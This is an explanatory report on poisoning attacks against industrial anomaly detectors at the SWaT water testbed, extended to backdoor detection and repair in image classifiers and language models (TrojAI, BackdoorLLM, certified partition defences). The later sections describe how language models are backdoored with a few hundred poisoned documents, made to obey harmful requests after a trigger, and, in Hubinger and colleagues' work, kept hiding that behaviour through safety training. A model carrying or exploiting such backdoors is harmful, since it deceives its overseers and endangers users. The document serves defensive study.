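The plant is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). Goh, Adepu and colleagues write in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* that it filters about 5 gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages. The best-known recording dates from December 2015. According to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the plant ran normally for seven days and under attack for four, while researchers recorded the values of 51 sensors and actuators. SUTD counts 41 attacks in those four days, but Kravchik and colleagues count 36.

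The original recording of normal operation was contaminated. The researchers started it while the plant was still emptying a storage tank, which is maintenance rather than normal operation. For 30 minutes, about 0.4 per cent of the file, the tank's level reading changed although no water was flowing in or out. Training on this recording may teach a detector that such a mismatch is normal, although a tampered level meter could produce the same one. SUTD now also offers a version without that half hour.

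### How the test worked

Ozbek and colleagues discarded seven signals that never changed, which left 44. For ten of the detectors, they randomly assigned 70 per cent of the rows to training, 15 per cent to validation and 15 per cent to testing. The detectors learned only from the normal rows in the training set. The researchers used the validation set, which includes labelled attacks, to choose each detector's alarm threshold, and the test set to score the detector. They contaminated only the training rows. The eleventh detector reads sequences of rows, so they split its data separately and kept the rows in time order.

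The training set held about 276,709 normal rows, so 1 per cent is 2,767 rows, or 46 minutes of readings taken every second. Five detectors learned from a random sample of 50,000 rows, because their computing needs grow quickly with the amount of data. For these detectors, 1 per cent is about 500 rows.

In the first kind of contamination, random injection, the researchers picked attack rows at random and added them to the training set as if they were normal, as could happen if a plant deleted the wrong hour of data after an attack. For similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack rows closest to the average normal row, which a person checking the data would be less likely to notice. For feature-noise injection, they instead changed the values in some of the normal rows by small random amounts, as an intruder or a faulty script might do in the historian.

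The researchers tried each kind of contamination at 1, 3, 5 and 10 per cent of the clean training rows, and repeated every test with three seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. This produced 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

### F1 and the false-negative rate

Suppose a test has 1,000 rows, of which 100 come from attacks. A detector raises an alarm on 90 rows, and 80 of these alarms are correct. It has raised 10 false alarms and missed 20 attack rows.

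precision (share of alarms that are right) = 80 / 90 = 0.89

recall (share of attack rows caught) = 80 / 100 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

false-negative rate = 20 / 100 = 0.20

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, but a useless one can score above 0. About 12 per cent of the rows in the SWaT test come from attacks, so a detector that raised an alarm on every row would score 0.22.

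Both measures count rows rather than attacks. If a detector raises an alarm only after the first five minutes of a 25-minute attack, it has missed a fifth of the rows but caught the attack. Another detector could miss the same share of rows by failing to detect several short attacks. The water company's monthly replay of twenty simulated attacks counts whole attacks, so its results are not directly comparable with these scores.

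### Which detectors failed

The table lists the detectors in order of F1 score on clean data. The last column gives each detector's largest fall in F1 under any kind and amount of contamination.

| Detector | What it treats as normal | Clean F1 | Clean false-negative rate | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE (sequence autoencoder) | A sequence of 30 rows that it can reproduce | 0.881 | 0.203 | 0.442 |
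| LOF (local outlier factor) | A row about as tightly packed as its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.137 | 0.660 |
| ABOD (angle-based) | A row with neighbours in many directions | 0.874 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
| AE (autoencoder) | A single row that it can reproduce | 0.867 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| KNN (nearest neighbours) | A row close to its fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.226 | 0.648 |
| SVM (one-class support vector machine) | A row inside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.292 | 0.068 |
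| PCA (principal component analysis) | A row that fits the main patterns in which signals vary together | 0.813 | 0.308 | 0.045 |
| HBOS (histogram-based) | A row in which each signal has a common value | 0.771 | 0.343 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF (cluster-based) | A row near a large cluster of training rows | 0.754 | 0.387 | 0.182 |
| IForest (isolation forest) | A row that takes many random splits to separate from the rest | 0.733 | 0.416 | 0.000 |
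| MCD (minimum covariance determinant) | A row near the centre of the data after trimming outliers | 0.726 | 0.321 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage. At 1 per cent, LOF fell from 0.876 to about 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than a detector that flags every row. Each missed more than about 70 per cent of attack rows in at least one condition.

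KNN, LOF and ABOD score a new row using the few training rows closest to it. If the roughly 500 attack rows in KNN's training sample came evenly from 36 attacks, there would be about 14 from each. KNN uses only the distance to the fifth-nearest row, so when the same attack appears in the test, there is probably a close match and KNN does not flag it. LOF and ABOD use neighbourhoods of 20 and 10 rows, which a few attack rows can change completely.

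PCA, HBOS, IForest and SVM instead summarise the training data as a whole. PCA might learn that a tank's level rises when the inflow exceeds the outflow, and a few attack rows among hundreds of thousands hardly change that pattern. HBOS counts how often each signal falls into each of ten ranges, and the attack rows barely change these counts. IForest builds 100 decision trees from 256 rows each, so at 1 per cent contamination a typical tree contains only two or three attack rows.

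The water plant's detector is an autoencoder (AE), so the AE result is the most relevant to it. The AE's score fell gradually, to about 0.566 at 10 per cent random injection. Ten per cent of the plant's monthly data is three days' worth, and staff would probably notice that much attack data.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low percentages, though LOF, KNN and ABOD failed badly at 10 per cent. The rows nearest the average may come from only a few attacks, so the detector could still recognise the others. Ozbek and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean random selection is stronger than a carefully optimised attack.

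Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was weak, typically 15 per cent of a signal's usual variation. If a flow reading normally varies by 10 cubic metres an hour around its average, the noise would typically add or subtract about 1.5. The intruder in the constructed May attack lowered a flow of 200 by as much as 11.2, and always in the same direction. Unlike a steady shift, random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of rows.

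### Choosing a detector from these results

Ozbek and colleagues conclude that PCA and SVM offered the best balance in their tests. They are right that a ranking on clean data is a poor guide, but so is stability alone. IForest did no worse under contamination, yet it missed 42 per cent of attack rows when trained on clean data. With clean training data, PCA missed 31 per cent and LOF only 14, so a company that is certain its training data is clean would do better with LOF.

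Few companies can be certain that their normal data is clean, and even the SWaT researchers needed a second version of theirs. A company could run PCA beside its existing autoencoder. If a newly trained autoencoder missed simulated attacks that PCA still caught, an engineer would have a reason to inspect that month's data. The study did not test this combination.

PCA trained in 1.5 seconds and KNN, the slowest detector, in just over four minutes, so training time should not determine which detector a plant chooses if it retrains monthly.

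### Neighbouring seconds in the training and test data

The random split may exaggerate how badly LOF, KNN and ABOD failed. A plant changes little from one second to the next, so the rows for 10:00:04 and 10:00:05 are almost identical. A random split can put the first in the training set and the second in the test set.

Nearly every normal test row has a near copy in the training set, which probably inflates the scores of detectors that look for close neighbours when the training data is clean. Under contamination, near copies lower those detectors' scores. At 1 per cent of the full training set, the 2,767 injected rows make up about one in twenty of all the attack seconds in the data. At 10 per cent, the injected rows make up about half. KNN then fails to flag an attack row partly because its training set includes rows recorded a few seconds earlier or later in the same attack.

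A fairer test would use different attacks for injection and testing, for example by injecting rows from the first 18 and testing on the other 18. KNN might still recognise many of the second 18. The existing result applies to a narrower case, in which an attacker plants examples of the attack he intends to repeat.

The split can't explain the whole difference, because PCA and HBOS stayed stable on the same split. But LOF's loss at another plant would probably differ from 0.48.

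The LSTM-AE result has different weaknesses. The detector learns from sequences of 30 consecutive seconds, but the injected rows were separate seconds from across the attack period. The researchers appended these rows to the normal data before cutting it into sequences, so the detector learned from sequences that no real attack would produce. Some injected rows may also have appeared in its test data, because they came from the other detectors' training set rather than its own split. Its fall to 0.440 is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a real hour of mislabelled data.

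### A row count that doesn't match

Ozbek and colleagues say that the data for their ten other detectors combines SWaT's normal and attack files and has 449,919 rows. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, gives exactly that number of rows for the attack period alone, and about 495,000 for normal operation. Together the two files have about 945,000 rows. At one row per second, that is just under the 11 days that SUTD describes.

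The ten detectors therefore appear to have learned only from the attack-period file. The study's 12.14 per cent share of attack rows supports this, because the share would be about 6 per cent if the pool included both files.

If so, the "normal" training rows came from the gaps between attacks, when tanks and filters may still have been recovering from the last one. The clean baseline may therefore have included some effects of the attacks. The ten detectors can still be compared with each other because they all used the same rows. LSTM-AE trained on the separate normal file, which is another reason not to compare its score closely with theirs.

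### Other limits of the study

The researchers chose a new threshold for each contaminated detector using clean data with labelled attacks, which few plants have. The water company would have to set its threshold from the same month of data that the intruder altered, so its detector could perform worse than those in the study.

The neural detectors also had an advantage in tuning. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 versions of the AE and 216 of LSTM-AE, and chose the final versions partly by how well they withstood 10 per cent similarity-targeted injection. Of the other detectors, they tuned only PCA and SVM. Despite this advantage, the neural detectors lost much more performance than PCA.

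The smallest amount of contamination tested, 1 per cent, equals seven hours of the water plant's month of data. The hour of attack data that entered through a clock error is 60 rows, or 0.14 per cent. That might barely affect an autoencoder. KNN might still miss that attack, because 60 rows are more than enough to supply five close matches.

The study compares detectors but doesn't test any added defence, such as the water plant's simple filter. That filter could help considerably against injected attack rows. Trained on clean data, the AE caught about 80 per cent of them. If the plant's autoencoder did as well and the company deleted every minute of data that triggered an alarm, seven hours of unlogged attack data would shrink to about an hour and a half.

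However, the filter can miss later tampering because the live detector checks readings only as they arrive. If an intruder rewrites them in the historian a week later, the detector never checks the new values. The engineer could close much of this gap by running the previous month's detector over the exported rows just before training.

Finally, the test does not tailor the contamination to the detector. As Ozbek and colleagues note, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009 that deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors. PCA's small losses on SWaT show that it tolerates contamination that isn't tailored to it, but a skilled attacker might still defeat it.

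### Attackers who adjust to the detector

Moshe Kravchik, Asaf Shabtai and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel studied such attackers between 2020 and 2022. In their work, the attacker knows the detector and poisons it slowly over several rounds of retraining.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to hide ten SWaT attacks from an autoencoder and failed with all ten at full strength. Weaker versions of four attacks went undetected. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of these. The fourth had never exceeded the alarm threshold of 0.2, and when they lowered the threshold to 0.1, they found no way to poison the detector. They argued that physical processes make a detector hard to manipulate. For example, a false tank level has to agree with the flows in and out of the tank.

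A year later, Kravchik and colleagues hid all seven of the SWaT attacks they tried from a detector that examined only two readings at a time. Four of the attacks needed just one poisoned stretch of data. When the detector examined 30 readings at a time, their simpler method still hid six of the seven, using between 5 and 39 poisoned stretches.

The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The first used SWaT's recorded attacks, some of which push a reading far outside its normal range. The second simulated attacks by altering normal data, and no alteration was larger than the signal's full normal range. The researchers also changed the autoencoder's output layer and the way they retrained it. The reversal is a good reason to distrust any claim of robustness that rests on one group's failure to find an attack.

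Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the attacks to two other water datasets and succeeded again. They also tested an attacker who is wrong about the type of detector, by designing poison for an autoencoder and feeding it to a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals. In all 70 configurations, the poison failed to hide the attack. It did reduce the second detector's residual by a similar amount, so an attacker who pushed the poisoning further might have succeeded.

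The same researchers also tested poisoning on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Its controllers reacted to each false reading by changing other signals, which set off the detector's alarms. The false readings could also shut the plant down too early. The attack therefore required one model to predict the plant's reaction and another to predict shutdowns.

These obstacles protect a plant against someone who tampers with a meter, but they do little against an intruder in the historian, because the controllers never respond to his edits. Unless the company runs an old detector over the exported rows, he doesn't need to change the data gradually. He could write the finished attack pattern into the May data and let the June detector learn it in one step.

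### Defences that Kravchik and colleagues tried

The simplest defense was to lower the alarm threshold. When Kravchik and colleagues lowered it from 0.2 to 0.1 for three of the attacks, the attacker needed more poisoned data and often failed. On SWaT they could lower it to as little as 0.05 without false alarms. A working plant changes more over a year than a testbed does in 11 days, so its operators might not be able to lower the threshold as far without causing false alarms.

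They also had the detector examine longer sequences. This usually required more poisoned data and reduced accuracy only slightly. The average F1 fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

A third idea was to run two detectors, one with short sequences and one with long, and raise an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, one attack succeeded after 8 poisoned stretches against the short-sequence detector and 5 against the long-sequence one, but needed 62 to defeat both together. At a plant that retrains monthly, 62 stretches could take more than five years if each needed its own retraining, although an attacker might fit several into a month.

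In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and Shabtai found that the amount of poisoned data an attacker needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. Their tests added new data to older data, whereas the water plant discards everything older than 30 days. An intruder who controls all of May's data therefore has no clean records to outweigh. The company could keep a few months of carefully checked data and mix it into each training set, but would have to replace it after a major change to the plant.

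### Other industrial data

Researchers can use newer recordings than the one from 2015. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* includes SWaT releases from February and March 2026, and several from the years between. These releases would suit a test of repeated retraining, because they come from one testbed and the process drifts from one release to the next. In one release from December 2019, malware on the engineering workstation stole historian data and disrupted the process. The water plant's case is similar, except that the intruder there rewrites the data instead of stealing it.

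| Dataset | Process | What it could add to a poisoning test |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, later releases | Water treatment | Drift over a decade; malware on a workstation |
| CISS 2019 | SWaT under attack by red teams | Attacks by people outside the usual research group |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed, 126 signals | A second water process |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network, 43 signals | Several tanks and pumps across a wider area |
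| HAI | Turbine and pumped-storage power, 84 sensors and actuators | A power process with 50 attacks |
| Sherlock | Power grids of three sizes | Whether results hold as a network grows |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | Controllers that react to false readings |

Each dataset needs careful handling. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the university removed readings from periods when the WADI plant was unstable. SWaT's attack data has an 81-second gap, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. HAI already separates anomaly-free training data from a test set in which one row in 40 is abnormal, according to IEEE DataPort. That separation would prevent the mixing of neighbouring seconds that affects the Ontario Tech results.

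These recordings contain attacks on the physical process, so a researcher studying poisoning generally has to add the poison. Ozbek and colleagues cite two recent papers on poisoned industrial detectors. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) propose a defence with provable guarantees, and Jiang and colleagues (2026) present a stealthy backdoor. Such guarantees are older outside industry. For example, in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved limits on how far an attacker under external constraints could shift a simple detector of malicious web traffic.

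### What a test of defences would need

The Ontario Tech researchers have published their code and settings, so others could build on their work. The benchmark would need several additions to help a water company choose a defence as well as a detector.

- Run every detector with and without the defence, and report what the defence costs on clean data. A filter that deletes every unusual row might stop poisoning but also remove the first hot week of summer, and the detector would then raise false alarms in the next one.
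- Include slow shifts in one signal, continuous hours of mislabelled attack data and edits to stored records, as well as random rows. Start below 1 per cent, because an hour in a month is only 0.14 per cent.
- Split the data by time and keep whole attacks together. Report separately how well the detector recognises attacks that were in its training data and attacks that were not.
- Set the alarm threshold without labelled attacks, and in some runs let the contamination reach the data used to set it.
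- Retrain at least twelve times in a row on data that drifts naturally. A defence that works once may fail when each month's detector helps to select the next month's data.
- Give the attacker a stated number of signals and a stated amount of time, and include an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.
- Use at least one process other than water treatment, and one simulation in which the controllers react.
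- Count the attacks caught, the delay before the first alarm and the false alarms per month, alongside F1.

A town water company could not run all of this, but a detector vendor could do so on public data before each major release. The company could then ask in its tender for one result, such as how many of twenty attacks the detector still catches after six months of slowly falling flow readings.

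## Tests of poisoning and backdoor defences outside industry

Ozbek and colleagues compared industrial detectors without adding any defences. Most tests of added defences use image classifiers and language models rather than plant data. Few of the scores apply to a water plant, but the tests show how a defence can do well in one setting and fail in another. One of the defences also has a proof that holds for any kind of data.

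### Five kinds of defence

| Defence | How it works | Possible use at the water plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes suspicious records before training | Run last month's detector over the exported rows | Poison can look like normal data |
| Robust training | Limits the influence of a few bad records on the model | Choose a detector such as PCA, which a few bad rows barely change | An attacker can tailor the poison to the method |
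| Inspection | Looks for signs of a backdoor in the finished model | Search for physically impossible readings that the detector accepts | The inspector needs some idea of what to look for |
| Repair | Removes the bad behaviour, or blocks inputs that set it off | Retrain on an older month that staff trust | Traces may remain |
| Certified defence | Proves that a limited number of bad records cannot change a prediction | Train many small detectors and let them vote | Each detector learns from little data |

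Filtering is the most obvious defence for an operator, who controls the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues that simple filters for unusual records did not stop. The attack poisoned the human preference data that developers use to align a language model, and corrupting as little as 0.5 per cent of that data could lead to harmful behaviour.

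Robust training leaves the bad records in place but changes how the model learns from them. In Zhang and colleagues' method for images, one model learns the false link between a trigger and a label, and a second model then learns to classify images without relying on that link.

Inspection and repair matter most to someone who receives a finished model. The water company can discard a suspect detector and train another in minutes, but a large language model may have cost its owner too much to discard.

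### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest test of inspection methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA calls a backdoor a "trojan". It assumed that a buyer gets a model from an outside supplier and cannot see its training data. The water company is in that position when the vendor delivers its first detector, but not when the company retrains the detector on data from its own historian.

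NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers of artificial neurons, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the early rounds, the test team pasted a coloured polygon onto pictures of some traffic signs and changed the labels, so that the model learned to misread those signs when they were marked. They also put the polygon on other signs but kept the correct labels, so that the model would not learn to misread every sign with a polygon.

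In each round, NIST published some of the models and told the teams which had backdoors. The teams used these to build their detection software. NIST kept a second group of models for the official test and usually a third to check whether teams had tuned their software too closely to the second. In later rounds, NIST published fewer models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

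The teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on the withheld models using its own computers, with no network connection. For each model, the software had to return the probability that the model contained a backdoor. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Because the teams never received the withheld models, they could not examine difficult ones by hand, which would have tested the researchers' skill rather than their software.

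NIST first scored the answers by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a confident answer is wrong. For a clean model, the penalty is:

penalty = −ln(1 − stated probability of a backdoor)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.69 at a stated probability of 0.5, 2.30 at 0.9 and 6.91 at 0.999. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their software any better at telling the models apart. In August 2020 the team from Indiana University Bloomington had an average penalty of 6.19, compared with 0.69 for answering 0.5 every time, although its software ranked models better than chance.

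NIST later made AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, its main score. AUC is the chance that the software assigns a higher probability of having a backdoor to a randomly chosen model that has one than to a randomly chosen clean model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC does not help the buyer choose the probability at which to reject a model.

### What the best detectors achieved

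The teams mainly used two methods. One is weight analysis, which calculates statistics from a model's parameters and compares them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but signs of a backdoor are hard to find in large models, so it works best on small ones.

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give a particular wrong answer on many different examples. If the search finds an unusually effective change, the model probably has a backdoor. This method takes much more computing and usually assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the competition.

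The table gives the highest AUC that they list for trigger inversion in six rounds.

| Type of model | Round | Withheld test models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifier | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detector | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Game-playing agent | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Classifier of network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
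| Large language model | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The network round was probably the closest to plant security, because its models distinguished ordinary traffic from traffic from infected computers. The test team hid triggers in the contents of data packets and left all the training labels correct. At an AUC of 0.71, the software would rate the clean model as more likely to be backdoored in 29 of every 100 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model.

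The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because that round had only 12 test models and their triggers were fixed phrases. When the test team gave a model the first word of its trigger, the model often completed the rest. For example, a model given "mercury" added "laboratory thermometer". The team later made the task harder by using models that answered a question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

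Purdue University's winning software for language models, BAIT, looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. It takes each word or word fragment that could begin that output and adds it to the end of a set of ordinary prompts. BAIT flags the model if it then continues all the prompts with the same text at an unusually high probability.

To adapt this idea for the water plant, an engineer could search for physically impossible combinations of readings that keep the detector's residual below its threshold, such as a full tank with inflow, no outflow and a falling level. Slow poisoning needs no trigger, so searching only for triggers could miss it.

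### Why removing a backdoor is difficult

IARPA extended TrojAI to cover the repair of backdoored models in its second phase, which began in 2022. One repair method, SEAM, retrains a model on clean examples with random labels until the model loses both its normal skill and the backdoor, then restores the skill with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

NIST scored repairs by fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of the model's accuracy kept

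Suppose a trigger works 90 per cent of the time before a repair and 18 per cent afterwards, while accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent. The repair has removed 0.80 of the attack's success and kept 0.95 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

In the 2024 image round, a method called PSMA scored 0.97, compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the model's weights. PSMA had learned from 288 earlier traffic-sign classifiers, half with known backdoors, and an operator would rarely have such a collection.

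The results for language models were much worse, with a best fidelity of about 0.52 on a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce. A clean model has no attack to remove, so NIST counts the first factor in its fidelity score as 1. If half the test models were clean, software that changed nothing would average 0.50.

Trying to remove a backdoor can also hide it. Hubinger and colleagues built language models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, then tried to correct them with standard safety training, but the backdoor behaviour survived. Training on examples designed to provoke that behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in more tests.

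Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. They also found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", shortcuts that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. These shortcuts caused false alarms during the programme, although an attacker could exploit some of them.

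They recommend that organisations combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters on live inputs and continuous monitoring. They also want a specialist team or certification body to test models before critical use. This is sensible advice for a detector vendor, but TrojAI offers little evidence on which data filter an operator should choose, because the programme mostly left out methods for finding poisoned records.

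### Rankings change with the test

TrojAI's rankings often changed from one round to the next. Indiana's AUC was 0.61 on images in February 2021, 0.95 on text in March and 0.79 on a different set of text models in April. Purdue led the research institute SRI on images in August and December 2020, but SRI led in February 2021. A buyer who chose a supplier from one round's results could have picked one that did badly in the next.

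The test team also ran the software from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. A team from ARM and the University of California San Diego did well in its own December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's early entries scored very well on the published practice models and badly on the withheld ones. Its later versions did worse on the practice models and better on the withheld ones, a sign that they had stopped memorising the practice models.

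Many detectors coped with a change in the model's design or source data, but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Their performance also depended on the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to the dataset in that test, not to a detector's general quality.

Before shared benchmarks, each research group tended to test its own defence under its own conditions. *BackdoorBench* (2024) was intended to make comparisons fairer by running 20 attacks and 32 defences on shared code. It covers five poisoning percentages, four types of model and four datasets. Its 11,492 tests of an attack against a defence leave most of the 51,200 possible combinations untested.

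*BackdoorLLM*, which Li, Huang and colleagues updated in 2025, applies a similar approach to language models. Besides poisoned training data, it covers direct changes to a model's weights, manipulation of its internal signals and attacks on its written reasoning. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor that rarely works by itself can still make it much easier to get past a model's safety rules. A defence that reduced the backdoor's own success rate could therefore score well but still leave a serious weakness.

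They also found signs that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, so a ranking based on small models may not hold for large ones. Rankings also depend on which methods are compared and how well each is tuned. BAIT's developers reported an average AUC of 0.98 for their software and 0.61 for other methods, but they had adapted those methods from other tasks themselves, and the original designers might have tuned them better.

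### Attackers who know the defence

Most benchmarks reuse attacks designed before the defence being tested existed. A real attacker can study the defence first, and some vendors describe theirs in brochures. An adaptive attack tests how well a defence works against an attacker who has studied it.

The alarm-based filter that Kravchik and colleagues studied failed against an attacker who knew the detector. The attacker could keep the slow poisoning below the alarm threshold and hide all seven SWaT attacks. If the researchers had tested only crude poison, the filter would have removed it and appeared to work.

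Reese and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a cat-and-mouse game, in which adaptive attacks easily break defences based on rules of thumb. The TrojAI test team included some triggers that were hard for particular detectors to find. For example, many trigger inversion methods look for a small patch in an image, so the team used colour filters that changed the whole image.

In one track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants built networks with backdoors, and the organisers scored the networks on how well they evaded several detectors. The organisers' paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, also lists tracks for detecting backdoors, predicting their target and reconstructing their triggers.

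A detector vendor could copy this approach by giving a separate team the full design of its filter and a month to get poisoned data past it. Any attack that worked would reveal a weakness the vendor could fix. If the filter stopped every attack, the result would be less conclusive, because another team might find a better one, as Kravchik's group did when it returned to the problem a year after its first attempt.

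### How many poisoned records does an attacker need?

Tests usually state the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can be misleading. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch.

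Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

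The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the output was noticeably gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with increases above 200, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had used 0.1 per cent, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

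The pattern also appeared in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

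These backdoors were narrow, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching one. The researchers did not test whether backdoors introduced during initial training would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and they left defences to future work. Their largest model was small by current standards.

Even so, a contamination limit in per cent means little without the size of the dataset. A limit of 0.1 per cent is 43 rows in the water plant's month of minute-by-minute data, but would be 2,592 rows if the plant recorded every second. The second figure looks much more protective, but some attacks may still need only a few dozen rows. A test should report both the percentage and the number of corrupted records, and preferably the period they cover.

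The number of poisoned samples an attack needs is not always constant, however. A likely reason it stayed constant in these experiments is that no clean document contained the trigger, so extra clean text provided no counterexamples to the poison. A KNN detector can behave similarly, because five close matches to an attack can be enough to hide it, however many normal rows the training data contains. When Kravchik and Shabtai poisoned a detector slowly, the clean data did provide counterexamples, and the amount of poison they needed grew almost in proportion to the training set. A plant that doubles its training data may therefore gain real protection against slow poisoning but almost none against a planted pattern.

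### A guarantee from many small models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defence that does not depend on guessing the attacker's method. The defence divides the training data into *k* separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each record to a group based only on the record's content. All *k* models vote on each prediction, and the defence returns the answer with the most votes.

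An inserted or deleted record changes only one group, so it can affect only one model. Suppose the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*. The margin is:

*m* = *a* − *b*

In the worst case, the affected model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then has *a* − 1 votes and the runner-up *b* + 1, so the margin falls by two. After *r* bad records, it is at least:

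*m* − 2*r*

The winner is safe as long as *r* is less than *m*/2. If *r* is exactly *m*/2, the vote could be tied, and the result then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

For example, if 80 of 100 small detectors vote to raise an alarm and 20 do not, the margin is 60. The alarm is certain to be raised even if up to 29 records are inserted or deleted, or 30 if the company treats a tie as an alarm. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one group and the new version may enter another, so the limits for altered records are 14 and 15.

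The operator doesn't need to know which records are bad, because a model trained on the poisoned set gives the same answer as one trained on the clean set, as long as the two sets differ by no more than the guaranteed number of records. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in those records, so an adaptive attack has no advantage within that limit.

**One per cent of the SWaT data.** Ozbek and colleagues injected 2,767 attack rows into a training set of 276,709 normal rows. The largest possible margin is *k*, when every model agrees, so even a unanimous vote withstands only about *k*/2 bad records:

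*k*/2 ≥ 2,767, so *k* ≥ 5,534

276,709 / 5,534 ≈ 50 rows for each model

A detector has to learn how 44 signals normally behave from those 50 rows. If the attacker altered 2,767 existing rows instead of adding new ones, the company would need 11,068 models, each trained on 25 rows. Any disagreement between the models would increase the number of models needed.

Collecting more data at the same level of contamination doesn't help. If a share *p* of the records is bad, the company needs at least 2*p* times as many models as records, so each model gets at most 1/(2*p*) records. At 1 per cent, that limit is 50 records, however much data the plant has. For the hour of attack data that entered the water plant's records through a clock error, 120 models with 360 rows each could be enough.

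Levine and Feizi's own results show the loss in accuracy. The last column gives the number of inserted or deleted images at which half the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
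| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

A model can learn to recognise digits from 20 examples, so splitting the data worked well. Photographs are harder, and using more models weakened the guarantee because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. A water plant is probably easier to learn than photographs in some respects, since its signals follow physical rules, but only testing would show how well 5,534 tiny detectors would work.

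*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened the method's guarantees by using each record in several models in a planned way. Further gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if an unproven conjecture about the limits of any defence is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided it uses the model that learns from the fewest examples. An operator may then benefit more from a detector that learns well from little data than from a better voting scheme.

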